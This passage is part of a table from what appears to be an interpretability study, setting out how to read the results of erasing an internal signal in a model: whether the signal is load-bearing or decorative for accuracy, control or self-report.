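| Above chance | Not down | Unchanged | The test says nothing about need, because the model may be using what survived. |
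| At chance | Down | Changed | The signal is load-bearing for accuracy, probably through checking, if the specificity checks pass and most of the harm falls on wrong first answers. |
| At chance | Down | Unchanged | The erasure probably damaged the answer or the sense of difficulty. If the specificity checks rule this out, the model uses the signal in a way that the test did not measure. |
| At chance | Not down | Changed | The signal is load-bearing for control or report, and decorative for accuracy on this task. |
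| At chance | Not down | Unchanged | The signal is decorative for every outcome tested, unless a copy survives that none of the probes can read. |
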